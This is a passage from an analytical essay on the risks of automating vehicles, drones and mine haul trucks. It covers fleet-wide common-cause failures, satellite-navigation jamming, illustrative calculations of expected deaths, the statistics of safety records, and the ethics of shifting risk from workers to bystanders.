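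San Francisco had another case on 4 July 2026, when fireworks crowds caused gridlock. According to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, some Waymo robotaxis ran out of power and needed towing, and nobody reported an injury. Idling in the gridlock had drained their batteries, and the dead cars then blocked traffic for hours (Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*).

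All three events stopped a service, with no confirmed injuries. They show that a shared cause can halt many vehicles at once, but provide little evidence about how often such a cause would make many vehicles crash. A fault that made cars fail to brake would be far more dangerous than one that made them stop, and probably much rarer, since designers usually make the machines stop when a situation is unclear.

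### False positions at sea and in the air

Ships and aircraft both depend on satellite navigation, which their operators do not control. The signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, so a transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them and make receivers calculate a false position (spoofing).

During the war with Iran in early 2026, interference with satellite navigation affected roughly 1,100 ships in and around the Gulf, according to Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens*. Screens showed ships at airports, far inland and on top of a nuclear power plant. By April the interference had become sporadic and localised (JMIC, 2026). Interference also occurs far from any war. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes how it affected seven ships approaching Long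 Beach, California, late on 29 January.

Aircraft have the same problem. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, and a separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month (EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*). On 9 November 2026, interference reached aircraft in the Netherlands, and a group that campaigns for backup navigation suspects that a Russian naval ship caused it (RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026)).

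There are few clear cases of accidents, despite the large number of events. In June 2025, two oil tankers, the *Front Eagle* and the *Adalynn*, collided off the United Arab Emirates and caught fire. gCaptain reported that both were in an area of intense jamming, but S&P Global could not confirm the cause. A month earlier, the *MSC Antonia* had run aground off Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) discusses that grounding alongside Georgia Tech research on where spoofing is most common.

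These were overwhelmingly crewed ships and aircraft, so automation did not create the dependence on satellites. It can, however, remove the crew's ability to manage without them. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) notes that an experienced crew may be able to get a single ship through by looking out of the window. But ships also broadcast their positions to each other, so a spoofed ship appears in the wrong place on the screens of ships nearby. An uncrewed ship would need cameras and radar good enough to replace the view from the bridge, and software that recognises when the satellite position is wrong.

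### When nobody can take over

The loss of manual skills that Bainbridge described also affects how a company recovers from an outage. Ten years after automating, the company may have few people who can still do the work by hand, and some of its machines may have no cab or bridge for an operator. An outage that would have been a nuisance in the second year could then last much longer.

As an invented example, suppose a network failure stops 50 driverless trucks, and each takes 20 minutes to board, check and drive clear. Ten qualified people would finish in 100 minutes, but if the mine had only two left, they would need more than eight hours. Either way, someone has to board a truck 50 times, each time getting close to a machine whose state may be unclear, as in the 2019 near miss in Western Australia. With a crewed fleet, nobody would have to do this, because the drivers would already be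 in their cabs. Tired people who rarely do the job are also more likely to make mistakes on the last trucks than on the first.

The backup may fail from the same cause as the main system. San Francisco's power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A car that needs remote help when traffic lights are out depends on a network that may have lost power too, although Waymo attributes its delays in San Francisco to the number of requests.

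Institutions can also discourage people from using a backup. If a ship's crew used an unapproved one, such as an iPad with a better satellite receiver, and then had a collision, the insurer might not pay (Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*).

### One repair for every machine

The connections that spread a fault through a fleet can also spread the repair. After the power cut, Waymo announced a software update for all its cars. It also added an alert for sudden rises in requests for help with dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a blacked-out area so that cars there ask for help less often. Teaching thousands of taxi drivers a new rule would take much longer, and some would forget it. A company that updates its whole fleet after each failure could keep lowering its accident rate for years, a large advantage over a workforce where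 every new driver starts as a beginner.

But an update removes only a cause that someone has identified. The July gridlock happened in the same city less than seven months after the power cut, and it had a different trigger. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars still meet unexpected situations as the service expands to 15 American cities.

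Human errors aren't fully independent either. A bad rota can leave a whole night shift tired, a poor instructor can teach fifty drivers the same mistake, and fog can cause a pile-up among drivers who were all going too fast. Ten of the 37 questions in the IEC 61508 checklist concern human factors such as training and procedures. The crewed baseline therefore needs its own beta factor, and setting that factor to zero makes automation look worse than it is. Still, tired drivers rarely all make the same mistake within the same minute, so the human factor is probably lower than the one for automation.

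### Making a fleet failure smaller

In a staged release, a company installs new software on a few machines before the rest. Suppose a new version makes each machine fail on 1% of days, which would mean about ten failures a day across a full fleet of 1,000. If ten machines run it for two weeks first, there is a 76% chance that at least one fails and reveals the problem. If the fault makes each machine fail on only one day in 10,000, the chance drops to 1.4%. Staged releases are good at catching common faults, but they will usually miss a fault that appears only in a blackout unless the company simulates one during the trial.

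Diversity limits how many machines a single fault can affect. If half of the fleet used another supplier's software, and each version had the same chance of a shared failure as before, 500 machines would fail together about once in 137 years, instead of 1,000 once in 274 years. Expected deaths would not change, but the worst accident would be half as large. Rausand and Lundteigen add that some industries avoid diversity because it makes systems more complex and maintenance errors more likely.

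Scientific American describes a navigation test in the Mojave Desert in which researchers drove a vehicle for nearly 5 km through deliberate GPS jamming. They used signals from mobile phone towers to keep its position accurate to a couple of metres. This is a good backup against jamming but a poor one in a power cut, so whether two systems are diverse depends on which cause of failure the analyst is considering.

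The stopping state also matters. Stopping on the spot is usually safe for a haul truck, but not for a robotaxi in the path of an ambulance. Designers should ask whether the state would still be safe if every machine entered it at once, without remote help. A robotaxi would probably need to be able to leave the traffic lane by itself.

Regulators can also limit the size of a fleet. After the Wuhan outage, China stopped issuing new permits, so companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets (The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*). It gradually resumed issuing them after a safety review ended in late June. In 2023 San Francisco had objected to unlimited growth in robotaxi fleets, arguing that incidents would rise at least in proportion to the number of cars. In a shared failure, more machines stop together if the fleet is larger, and clearing the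 roads takes longer unless the company hires more people to recover them.

A permanent cap would also keep people in dangerous jobs that machines could do, so tying the limit to how many machines the company can recover in an hour makes more sense. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist, wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake (Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)). Either rule would require information that companies have been reluctant to give. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how many remote operators it had relative to the size of its fleet, or how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

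## What would the full count look like for one mine?

Suppose an open-pit mine employs 1,000 people, 600 of whom work around its 40 haul trucks. The 600 are made up of 200 truck drivers, 300 other pit workers (such as water-cart drivers and dozer operators), and 100 people who maintain the trucks or recover them when they stop. The mine then switches to 40 driverless trucks that haul the same amount. The table shows expected deaths per year in accidents involving the trucks. All the inputs are illustrative.

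| Group | Before | After | Change | Other harm, not converted into deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers | 0.020 | 0 | −0.020 | Sore backs and necks end |
| Other pit workers | 0.010 | 0.014 | +0.004 | Not estimated |
| Maintenance and recovery crews | 0.004 | 0.007 | +0.003 | Not estimated |
| Anyone in the pit, in a rare fleet-wide failure | 0 | 0.002 | +0.002 | Not estimated |
| Controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 | Headaches, poor sleep |
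| **Total** | **0.034** | **0.023** | **−0.011** | |

Expected deaths fall by about a third, from one every 29 years to one every 43, but two groups are worse off. A maintenance worker's chance of dying rises from 1 in 25,000 a year to about 1 in 14,000, and the chance for other pit workers rises from 1 in 30,000 to about 1 in 21,000. Both groups are still safer than the drivers, whose chance was 1 in 10,000. The fleet-wide row could represent a faulty software update that kills two people once every 1,000 years.

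### Are these numbers realistic?

ICMM, an association of 26 large mining companies, counted 39 deaths at its members' operations in 2025, or 0.014 per million hours worked, according to CIM Magazine's *ICMM highlights the need to strengthen critical controls*. OGN News gives a rate of 0.020 for Oceania, the highest of any region. If everyone at the imaginary mine works 2,000 hours a year, its truck accidents cause 0.017 deaths per million hours worked before the change.

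ICMM's rate covers every kind of accident, so the match is not as close as it looks. Mobile equipment caused 10 of the 39 deaths, or about 0.0036 per million hours, so the table's inputs are nearly five times the average for comparable accidents. A pit full of haul trucks should have a higher rate than an average that includes processing plants, but perhaps not that much higher. Dividing every row by five would leave the one-third fall unchanged, but confirming it from accident records would take five times as long.

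### What would cancel the gain?

The change prevents 0.011 deaths a year, so the benefit disappears if the risk to other pit workers is 0.025 deaths a year instead of 0.014. A risk of 0.025 would be two and a half times their risk with the crewed fleet.

The published evidence doesn't show which side of that line a real mine would be on. If deaths rose as much as the nearly fivefold increase in encounters with smaller vehicles that Pascoe and colleagues found, this row would be about 0.047 and the change would kill more people than it saved. Including incidents with other haulage-class vehicles, which became rarer, brings the increase down to about 1.4 times, the same as in the table. If deaths instead fell by the 90% that BHP claims for potentially fatal near misses, the row would be 0.001. Anyone assessing whether automation saved lives at a mine should therefore measure this row most carefully.

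The fleet-wide row would cancel the gain at 0.013 deaths a year, or one failure that kills two people about every 150 years. A mine that ran for 40 years would probably never have such a failure, so its own records couldn't rule out the risk. Rare events account for many mining deaths. In 2025, a rock fall in Chile and an inrush at a mine in Indonesia accounted for 13 of the 39 deaths. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins notes that 2019, the year of the Brumadinho dam disaster in Brazil, breaks the downward trend in ICMM's death statistics.

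The last test is about weights. The drivers' risk falls by 0.020 and everyone else's rises by 0.009, so the change stops looking worthwhile if each added death counts more than 2.2 times as much as a driver's death avoided. (Whether it should is a question of fairness.)

### If the mine hauls more

AMSJ quotes a BHP executive as saying that haulage with the company's driverless fleet costs 20% less than the average for its Western Australian iron ore business. Cheaper haulage may well lead a mine to move more rock. If every risk after the change grows in proportion to the amount of rock moved, the total changes as follows.

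| Haulage after the change | Expected deaths per year | Compared with the crewed mine |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 0.023 | 32% lower |
| 20% more | 0.028 | 19% lower |
| 48% more | 0.034 | Equal |
| Twice as much | 0.046 | 35% higher |

Deaths per tonne are a third lower in every row, so the rate doesn't show the increase, as with the inspection drones. But if the extra ore replaces ore from another crewed mine, the total is again about a third lower after counting the deaths avoided there.

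This calculation is easy to get wrong. Waymo's robotaxis have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. At 18% of the human crash rate, they would have to drive about 5.6 times the miles they replaced before they caused a net rise in crashes. Waymo mistakenly puts the threshold at an increase in driving of over 80%, which understates its own case.

### What converting the controllers' illness would assume

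The controllers' ill health has its own column because adding it to the deaths takes several guesses. Suppose that every five years the work gives one controller an illness that lasts ten years and takes away a tenth of full health. That is a loss of 0.2 healthy life-years per year. If a death is a loss of 40 healthy life-years, the illness is equivalent to 0.005 deaths a year, and the mine's total rises to 0.028. If the illness takes away a quarter of full health instead, the total rises to about 0.036 and the crewed mine looks safer.

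But the drivers' injuries would need converting too. In Pascoe and colleagues' study, crewed trucks had about 233 injuries to drivers and technicians per million hours. If the imaginary mine's trucks each run 6,000 hours a year, that would be 56 injuries a year. Even if only one in 50 had lasting effects, that would be about one a year, compared with one controller's illness every five years. A full conversion would probably favour automation, so converting only the controllers' illness would be misleading.

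### Which crewed fleet?

So far the baseline has been the mine's old crewed fleet. The mine could instead keep its drivers and fit the trucks with modern collision avoidance, which warns the driver or brakes when another vehicle is too close. The next table adds that option, again with invented numbers. The system helps truck drivers less than other pit workers because it doesn't stop a truck from running off a ramp.

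| Expected deaths per year | Old crewed fleet | Crewed fleet with collision avoidance | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Other pit workers | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Maintenance and recovery crews | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Fleet-wide failure | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |
| **Total** | **0.034** | **0.024** | **0.023** |

Against the better baseline, driverless trucks prevent a net total of only 0.001 deaths a year, and other pit workers face more than twice the risk. If the added deaths were counted 8% more heavily than the drivers' deaths, the gain would disappear.

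The right baseline is whatever the mine would otherwise have done. If the old trucks are due for replacement and new ones come with collision avoidance, the old fleet isn't a real alternative. Showing all three columns is better still, because it shows readers how much the result depends on the baseline. Sometimes the choice of baseline makes little difference. Waymo reports a study of insurance claims in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than the newest human-driven cars.

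### How little a clean record proves

The mine could wait and count deaths, but this would take a very long time. If the true rate is r deaths a year, and the deaths are independent, the chance of having none in N years is e^(−rN). That chance falls to 5% when rN is about 3, which gives a rule of thumb called the rule of three:

95% upper limit on the yearly rate, after N years without a death ≈ 3 ÷ N

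After ten years without a death, the upper limit is 0.3 deaths a year, almost nine times the crewed mine's total of 0.034. The crewed mine would have had a 71% chance of going ten years without a death. Showing that the rate is below the crewed total takes about 88 mine-years without a death (3 ÷ 0.034). Showing that it is below 0.014, the crewed figure for everyone except the truck drivers, takes about 214.

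Many mines together can complete 88 mine-years sooner than one mine can. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues counted 1,070 driverless trucks worldwide in 2022, enough to equip about 27 mines of this size. Together, those mines would reach the total in a little over three years. If the lack of public reports means that nobody has died, the industry has probably already completed 88 mine-years without a death. But real crewed mines may be safer than the one in this example, in which case the required record would be longer.

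A safer fleet would also usually fail the zero-death test. At the table's rate of 0.023, the chance of 88 mine-years without a death is 13%. Once deaths occur, the industry would have to compare the two rates. Showing that 0.023 is lower than 0.034 takes about 1,200 mine-years, with the standard 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

That calculation uses a formula from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report on the same problem for driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were 20% safer, it would take 11 billion miles to show the improvement. Kalra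 and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

A clean record is more persuasive when there were already good reasons to expect safety. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list makes this argument in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, drawing on research that revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the mine's real rate is 0.1 deaths a year and a 90% chance that it is the table's 0.023. Ten years without a death would lower the probability of the higher rate from 10% to about 5%, but if the engineer had started at 50%, it would still be 32%.

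### What large robotaxi fleets can now show

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, nearly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. Waymo still considers that too few miles to judge deaths separately. But its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance on comparable streets. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

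Injury crashes were also 93% less frequent for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. This is good evidence that automation can make roads safer for people outside the car as well as those in it, at least for this company in these cities.

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion in an independent study. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024 and reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, although it relied on Waymo's own mileage figures.

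Mines could produce similar evidence if they pooled their records. They would need to publish operating hours as well as incidents, and say who was hurt or nearly hurt.

### What near misses can add

Near misses are far more common than deaths, so they show a change much sooner. If near misses between trucks and other pit workers fell from 20 a year to 10, two years of records before the change and two years after would make chance an unlikely explanation. Near misses can also reveal a new kind of accident before it kills anyone, as when stopped trucks drove off while two workers were boarding them.

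Near misses can't easily be converted into deaths, though. With 20 near misses and 0.010 deaths a year, there is one death for every 2,000 near misses. Suppose automation cuts near misses to 10 a year, but there is now one death for every 700 because the remaining near misses happen at higher speed. Deaths would rise to 0.014 a year even though near misses had halved. The ratio of deaths to near misses could also fall, since a truck that reliably brakes ten metres away is less dangerous than a driver who swerves just in time. A mine would have to record speeds and stopping distances to find out how the ratio had changed.

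Injury rates have the same weakness. ICMM's members had their lowest recorded injury rate in 2025, yet deaths had generally risen since 2021, and ICMM found no consistent link between companies' injury rates and death rates. Some of that is random variation, since the average member had only 1.5 deaths in the year. Still, a falling injury rate isn't good evidence that the risk of death has fallen.

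### When the two sides count different things

Suppose a crewed mine and a driverless one each have 40 near misses. The drivers report 20 of theirs, while the driverless trucks' computers log 38. The driverless mine then appears almost twice as dangerous, though the two are equally safe. Road data have the same problem, since American drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police.

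The definition of a crash can reverse a result. For years, American rules required companies to report almost any contact involving a driverless car. For *Rise of the machines*, the full version of the insurers' study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read 736 of these reports and judged that only 22% described a crash that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. When only those crashes were counted, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers'. If the same share applied to Waymo's driverless cars, counting every report would have made its rate about 45% higher than human drivers'. In June 2025 the government raised the reporting threshold, so a later drop in reports may not mean fewer crashes.

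Mining injury rates need to be converted to the same number of hours before they can be compared. The US Department of Labor's *all-injury rate for mining industry reached historic low in 2025* gives 1.74 injuries per 200,000 hours for American mines, or 8.7 per million. ICMM's rate is 2.21 per million, so the American rate is about four times as high, though some of that gap may reflect what each counts as an injury.

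Companies' safety claims can also depend on who is blamed for an injury. OpenAutonomy's *When Robots Collide* (2025) repeats Caterpillar's statement that its driverless trucks had covered 90 million miles without a lost-time injury, one that keeps somebody off work. The water-cart driver in the 2014 collision had only minor injuries and might not be counted. An injury that the mine blamed on the other driver would not be counted either. For a fair comparison, a mine should set its definitions before the first driverless truck arrives and apply them to both fleets, whoever was at fault.

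## Is it fair to protect workers by exposing other people?

A change that lowers the total risk may still be unfair, because some people may gain safety while others lose it. At the imaginary mine, the change stopped looking worthwhile once an added death counted 2.2 times as much as a driver's death avoided. Philosophers and regulators disagree about whether an added death should ever count for more than one avoided.

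The power-line company that replaces its helicopter with small drones is a good test case. Suppose its line runs over a suburb of 10,000 people. Four crew members share the helicopter's 1,000 hours a year, flying in pairs. The drones would fly 5,000 hours a year from sheds along the line, so nobody would have to drive to them. The accident rates are the same invented ones as before.

| | Helicopter | Drones |
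|---|---|---|
| Crew, expected deaths per year | 0.020 | 0 |
| Residents, expected deaths per year | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| **Total** | **0.021** | **0.005** |
| Each crew member's yearly risk | 1 in 200 | 0 |
| Each resident's yearly risk | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 million |

The drones cut the total by about three quarters, but each resident's risk becomes five times as high.

### Counting every life equally

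The simplest view is that the company should choose the option with the fewest expected deaths. This view counts everyone equally, whatever their job or address, and it clearly favours the drones.

Critics object that this view ignores how the risk is shared out, but that doesn't count against the drones, which spread the risk from four people in serious danger to 10,000 people in very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each. Minimising the total means exposing the one person, because the expected deaths are 0.9 rather than 1. Many people would find it fairer to spread the risk, as the drones do.

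*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) discusses a harder case from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, which reduces expected deaths to 20. A second policy reduces them to 11 by almost eliminating the risk for 19 million people, but it makes the risk five times as high for the other million. Lenman considers the second policy objectionable unless something else justifies it, because other people's safety is no reason for the unlucky million to accept more danger. A resident living under the drones could object on the same grounds.

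Simpson and Müller apply this thinking to autonomous weapons, which protect one country's soldiers and may endanger another country's civilians. They set two conditions. The civilians' risk must be lower than it would be with an all-human army, and as low as technology allows. If both conditions are met, it doesn't matter that the soldiers gain more than the civilians do. The drones fail the first condition, because the residents were safer with the helicopter.

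This is a sensible default, since it makes a company look for safer drones before it asks residents to accept anything. But it seems too strict as an absolute rule, because it would leave four people with a 1 in 200 risk of dying each year to spare each resident an extra 1 in 2.5 million risk.

### Consent and pay

The helicopter crew chose their job and are paid for it, while the residents did not agree to the drones and are not paid. Many people think this makes the risk to residents harder to justify than an equal risk to the crew.

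Consent matters, but requiring it from everyone would be impractical. A single resident could ground the drones by refusing, and could also ground the helicopter and stop everyone else from driving through the suburb. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm can be and still violate someone's rights. He didn't think any particular probability was a credible cut-off, since stealing even a penny violates a right.

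The crew's consent may also be weaker than it looks. A pilot with a mortgage and only one local employer has little choice, and may not know whether the yearly risk of death is 1 in 200 or 1 in 2,000. Their pay is a rough check, because much of the evidence behind official values of a life comes from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs. At the $6.0 million per life that the US Environmental Protection Agency used, a 1 in 200 risk would correspond to $30,000 a year in extra pay. If the crew earn only a few thousand dollars more than they would in a safe job, they probably don't know the risk or can't easily refuse it.

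The crew's weak consent is a good reason to protect them. It also removes much of the contrast between them and the residents, though it doesn't show that the residents should bear the risk instead. Even a pilot who consented freely would lose as much by dying as a resident would.

Nearly everyone whose risk rises at the mine is an employee, but employees have not necessarily agreed to the new risks. A mechanic who took a job servicing crewed trucks did not agree to climb onto stalled driverless ones. A mine that relies on its workers' consent should ask them again when the work changes, and offer other work to anyone who refuses.

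### A ceiling for each person

Another approach gives every person a right to a minimum level of protection, whatever the total risk. HSE calls this an equity-based criterion and contrasts it with a utility-based one, which weighs benefits against costs. Its own framework combines the two. HSE treats a risk above a ceiling as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Below the ceiling, it mostly weighs benefits against costs, and it treats a risk under 1 in a million a year as generally insignificant. HSE confirmed in July 2024 that its inspectors still use this approach.

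HSE first proposed its ceilings, 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, for nuclear power stations. A risk of 1 in 1,000 was about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted, although fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. The public's ceiling is ten times lower because workers know about the risk and have some choice, while people who live near a plant can't choose and some are especially vulnerable. A risk of 1 in 10,000 was about the average person's yearly chance of dying in a traffic accident at the time.

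Limits like these support using the drones in this case, although they are often presented as a way to protect bystanders from arguments about total risk. Each crew member's risk is five times the limit for workers, while each resident's risk with the drones is 1/200 of the limit for the public.

HSE is stricter about new exposure. It advises against significant housing developments where a resident's risk of death from a nearby hazardous site would exceed 10 in a million a year. Refusing permission for new houses costs relatively little, while changing an existing site can cost a lot. A regulator could reasonably apply the same thinking to a new drone route, which is easier to move before the company builds its sheds. The drones would also meet this stricter standard.

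But a ceiling on each person's risk doesn't limit total deaths, and neither does SORA's hourly target. At the same individual risk, drones over 10 million people would kill about five of them a year. Averages can also hide unfairness. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Britain, but the incidents caused particular concern when landlords had skipped cheap safety checks. HSE responded with firm enforcement even though the average risk was below the level it treats as insignificant.

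To apply a ceiling, an analyst must find the most exposed person. *A methodology to define risk matrices*, by Bolbot, Theotokatos and colleagues, does this for a crewless ship on inland waterways. It distinguishes between people who profit directly from the ship and people who face its risks involuntarily. For someone in another boat, it counts only the time spent inside a zone around the ship. By its formula, the zone around a 100-metre ship moving at 10 knots is 800 metres across, and each encounter lasts about 2.6 minutes. An angler who met ten such ships every day would be exposed for nearly 160 hours a year, while a family on a boating holiday might be exposed for half an hour.

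British inspectors also look at the groups separately. According to HSE, they check that the risks to workers are as low as reasonably practicable, and then check the same for everyone else. The drone company therefore couldn't leave out an affordable parachute on the grounds that it had already saved its helicopter crew.

### Risk as a fair exchange

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that people have a right not to be put at risk by others. The right must have exceptions, or nobody could drive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he bases these exceptions on exchange. One driver may endanger another because the other may do the same in return. When people don't impose risks on each other equally, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

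Simpson and Müller borrow from *The Wind in the Willows* to describe a world that would fail this test. Only Toads own cars, while Rats, Badgers and Moles always walk. The walkers risk being run over and get no benefit from the driving.

The residents under the power line are better off than the Moles because they use electricity, and more frequent inspections may prevent fires and power cuts. The company's case would be weaker if the line supplied only a factory in the next county, or if complaints from a rich district had moved the flights over a poor one. The expected deaths could be the same in each case, so Hansson's test accounts for differences that the table of risks leaves out.

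But his view is hard to turn into a decision, because it includes no measure of how much benefit is enough, and almost any company can point to some benefit for the public. It works best as a question to put to a company about each group in the table, including the people who get no benefit.

### Is there a duty to take people out of danger?

The strongest argument for removing the crew comes from military ethics. In *Moral Predators* (2010), the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that armed forces have a duty to use uncrewed aircraft where they can. *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022) quotes the principle behind this duty: someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal should not expose that person to a potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot.

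The principle fits the helicopter case well, because the crew's risk achieves nothing if drones inspect the line equally well. But Strawser adds that the safer means must not violate the demands of justice or make the world worse. The principle therefore can't settle whether exposing the residents is unjust, which is the question in dispute. It does put the burden of proof on a company that wants to keep people in the helicopter.

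Military writers have debated whether soldiers may be protected by putting civilians at risk. Bohrer and Osiel, two legal scholars, distinguish three positions. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin put the safety of soldiers first, Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer give priority to civilians on either side, and David Luban values all lives equally. The philosopher McMahan uses the term "priority of combatants" for the view that soldiers may shift risk onto enemy or neutral civilians to avoid a greater risk to themselves.

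Walzer thinks soldiers must accept some extra danger to try to avoid killing civilians. Martin Shaw, a sociologist of war, criticises Western armies for transferring risk to local people. In the 1999 Kosovo War, according to Olsthoorn, about 500 civilians died and NATO lost nobody. Pilots could have bombed more accurately by flying lower, at greater risk to themselves.

Olsthoorn replies that a drone may avoid this tradeoff because it can fly low and slowly with nobody on board. Sending a crew to show courage would be perverse if it put both the crew and the civilians in more danger. Likewise, keeping the crew in the helicopter to inspect the power line is worth considering only because it makes the residents safer, and it would lead to five expected crew deaths for each resident's death avoided. Walzer doesn't say what ratio is acceptable, but five to one seems a lot to ask of people who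 are only inspecting cables.

Another objection to military drones is that they allow some attacks that nobody would have carried out with a crew. McMahan (2012), in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, notes that drones appeal to leaders whose citizens don't want to risk their own lives in a distant war. Olsthoorn accepts that drone attacks kill more civilians than no attack would. In the power line case, likewise, the residents' risk rises only because of the extra 4,000 hours of flying. Strawser's argument supports replacing the helicopter's 1,000 hours, but not the additional flights, which protect no crew.

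### Why a better average is not enough for automated cars

Public bodies have faced the same question with automated cars, which may protect their passengers more than they protect people outside. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. One permits such cars only if they are expected to cause less harm overall than human drivers, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. Another forbids people who help create traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved.

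The rule about sacrifice concerns accidents that a car can no longer avoid. It would forbid a car from swerving into someone on the pavement to save its passengers. It doesn't clearly forbid a design that slightly raises every pedestrian's risk over a year, because nobody has singled out a victim. The German rules therefore apply less clearly to the residents under the drones than the word "sacrifice" suggests.

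An expert group advising the European Commission went further in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). It recommended that no category of road user should face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. It also wanted the cars to adapt to pedestrians and cyclists, not the other way round.

In an invented example, suppose human drivers in a region cause the deaths of 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would cause the deaths of 50 people in cars and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by a fifth, so the balance of risks would be positive, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half. These cars would fail the European group's test until they became safer for pedestrians.

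In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen similarly argue that a lower average can hide negligent driving and a transfer of risk to vulnerable people. If a human driver runs a red light and kills someone, the law doesn't excuse that driver for having saved lives on other days. A company shouldn't be able to use its average as an excuse either. This seems right, and it matters most for faults that the company knows about and could fix.

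At least in some places, self-driving cars can reduce average risk without increasing the risk to pedestrians. A car with Waymo's record of far fewer injury crashes for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists would pass both the German test and the European one. But fewer injuries among pedestrians as a group could still hide a problem for some of them, such as wheelchair users.

### Compensation, consultation and weights

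A company can respond to unfairness by paying the people it exposes. At HSE's value of about £1 million for preventing a death, preventing the residents' extra 0.004 deaths a year would be worth £4,000, or 40 pence per resident. Sending out the payments would cost more than that, so the company could instead spend the money on something the residents share, or promise to compensate anyone a drone injures without requiring proof of fault. Simpson and Müller similarly argue that a company may be justified in selling a useful drug that harms a few patients, and still owe those patients compensation.

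However, no payment compensates the person who dies. Paying people in advance can also make unfairness worse. Poorer people tend to accept less money, so a company that looked for the cheapest agreement would fly over the poorest streets.

Consultation treats residents as people with a say, and it can reveal facts the company lacks, such as where children play. It can also lead to stricter rules than the measured risk alone would justify. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, British authorities consulted on licensing companies that run adventure activities. The historic risk was low, but the public supported licences because it expected a very high standard of care for young people. But well-organised groups can dominate a consultation, and asking people achieves little if the company has already decided on the route.

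Equity weights put the moral judgement into the sum itself:

weighted change = sum over groups of (weight × change in expected deaths)

If a crew death has a weight of 1 and a resident's death a weight of w, switching to drones changes the weighted number of expected deaths by −0.020 + 0.004w a year. The drones are the better choice if w is below 5. With a weight of 6, the company would keep a helicopter expected to kill 0.020 crew members a year to spare 0.004 residents.

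HSE says there are no generally agreed weights for comparisons such as a child's death with an elderly person's. Which group should get the higher weight is also open to dispute. Someone who cares most about consent would choose the residents, while someone who cares most about the people in greatest danger would choose the crew, whose risk is far higher to begin with. For income, British Treasury guidance suggests a weighting method by which a pound for someone on half the median income counts about 2.5 times as much as a pound for someone on the median, but it doesn't follow that anyone's death should count 2.5 times as much.

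Weights are still useful if the analyst reports the break-even value and leaves the choice of weight to people who can be held accountable for it. A single weighted total hides that choice, and a company could pick whichever weight gave the result it wanted.

### Where the positions agree

Suppose the drones carry parachutes that prevent 90% of the deaths on the ground. The residents' risk falls to 0.0005 deaths a year, half their risk from the helicopter. The total is lower, nobody's risk has gone up, and everyone is below HSE's ceilings. The residents still haven't consented, but they never consented to the helicopter's larger risk either. Lenman, Hansson and Strawser would have little to object to. Someone who cares only about the total would also want the parachutes, because they save more lives.

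If no parachute works and the extra flights are needed, Simpson and Müller's rule again conflicts with a simple count of lives. Under the rule, the crew would stay in the helicopter, while the count favors the drones. The count seems more persuasive here, because each crew member's risk falls by 12,500 times as much as each resident's rises.

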